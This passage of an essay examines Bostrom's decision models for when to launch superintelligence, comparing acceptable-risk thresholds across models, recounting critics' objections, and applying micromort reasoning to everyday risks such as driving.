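Bostrom's simplest model, in which a successful launch gives people now alive 1,400 years instead of 40, allows a risk of up to 97 per cent. His next model asks when to launch. It assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and a much lower rate m₁ afterwards, and that safety research reduces the initial risk p₀ at a steady rate r. The best time to launch is then

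t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the results for several starting risks. The 10 per cent row applies Bostrom's formula, and the other rows come from Bostrom's own results.

| Risk if launched now | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
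| 10% | launch now | launch now | wait 1.6 years |
| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | wait 14.3 years | wait 13.8 years | wait 4.6 years |

Micromorts make the reasoning easy to follow. In the model, everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, so a year's delay exposes each person to 25,000 micromorts. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the delay removes only 10,000 micromorts of AI risk. Under these assumptions, waiting a year is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

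But 25,000 is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by an average of 40 remaining years, as if people were equally likely to die at any age. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 7,800 micromorts per person per year. At that rate, a year's delay removes more risk than it adds, and the best policy is to wait a few years rather than launch immediately. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so Bostrom's figure is more reasonable for long delays.

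In the most useful of Bostrom's later, more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. This usually favours a pause of a few months or years between building a superintelligence and releasing it. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but warns that a badly designed pause could move development into secret military projects or become permanent.

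### How much are a thousand extra years worth?

Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk depend on how people value very long lives. He first treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. In one variation, people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, so most of the extra centuries add almost no value and the largest risk worth taking drops from 97 to about 44 per cent.

Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, because few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double their remaining years. The adjustment is mild, since under this formula a person would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double the time they have left.

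In Howard's model, by contrast, the 25-year-old would accept a risk of at most about 9 per cent to get Bostrom's 1,400 years at his present standard of living. The model assumes that no amount of extra money or time can make his future more than slightly better than the life he already expects. Howard chose the formula for ordinary lifespans and may never have thought about thousand-year ones, so the 9 per cent shouldn't be taken as a forecast of what people would choose. But the model shows that a consistent person could refuse Bostrom's operation at a 10 per cent risk.

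| Model | What survivors gain | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | Growth of 30% a year | 0.28% |
| Howard's example | 1,400 years of life | about 9% |
| Howard's example | Unlimited money | 10.3% |
| Values from Jones (2025) | Unlimited consumption | about 18% |
| Bostrom | 20 extra years | 33% |
| Bostrom, future discounted by 3% a year | 1,400 years of life | about 44% |
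| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life | 97% |

For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, these models lead to different conclusions about whether to go ahead at all. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve the difference, because the models are based on different assumptions about what people want.

The acceptable risk also depends on age. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner. If it would add 20 years to everyone's life, a man of 80 with nine years left could accept a risk of up to 69 per cent, while a man of 25 with 55 years left should refuse anything above 27 per cent. Unlike patients considering surgery, the two men could not choose separately, because a superintelligence would put both at risk.

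### Objections to the surgery argument

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. He said people want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue, and perhaps to live in a world they can understand, but Bostrom counts years and their quality instead, as if a planner could order the operation. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours moving quickly.

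Häggström finds this reply too convenient, because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while still publishing it. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Nobody seems to have asked them properly, and we would learn more from a survey than from refining the model further.

Another commenter said the moral assumption decides the result, because if only present people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, then of course they should gamble almost everything. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on future generations. That is true, but a government can favour its present citizens and still care whether anyone comes after them.

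Several commenters worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to enslave everyone else forever. Bostrom's main calculation includes only survival and extinction, and gives extinction a value of zero. Micromorts also leave out such outcomes, because they measure only the chance of death. Anyone who thinks these outcomes are likely should accept less risk than the model allows.

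One commenter also asked why the paper doesn't estimate the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom does include a scenario in which ordinary death rates fall sharply before launch. In that scenario it makes sense to wait longer, sometimes for decades if people discount the future only slightly. He agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason for delay, but noted that it has been slow so far.

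### Should people drive more carefully?

People on internet forums have argued that if AI may soon cure ageing, dying in a car crash today is a bigger loss than it used to be, so it is worth paying more to avoid each micromort from everyday risks such as driving.

A young adult with 57 years left loses one microlife for each micromort. If there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will give them 1,400 years left instead, their remaining life expectancy rises to about 326 years and they lose 5.7 microlives for each micromort. A 91-mile drive in the United States then takes away nearly three hours instead of 30 minutes, and a skydive takes away 13 hours instead of a little over two.

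The danger of extinction has a small effect in the opposite direction. Adding a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years reduces the 5.7 to 5.6. Someone who believes this estimate but expects no cure for ageing would value a micromort at about 0.9 microlives, so believing it would give them slightly less reason to drive carefully.

The increase is much smaller for someone with the preferences of Howard's 25-year-old. With the same 20 per cent chance of a 1,400-year life, his price per micromort rises from $2.43 to about $3.10. He might pay a little more for a safer car, but he would have no reason to give up driving.
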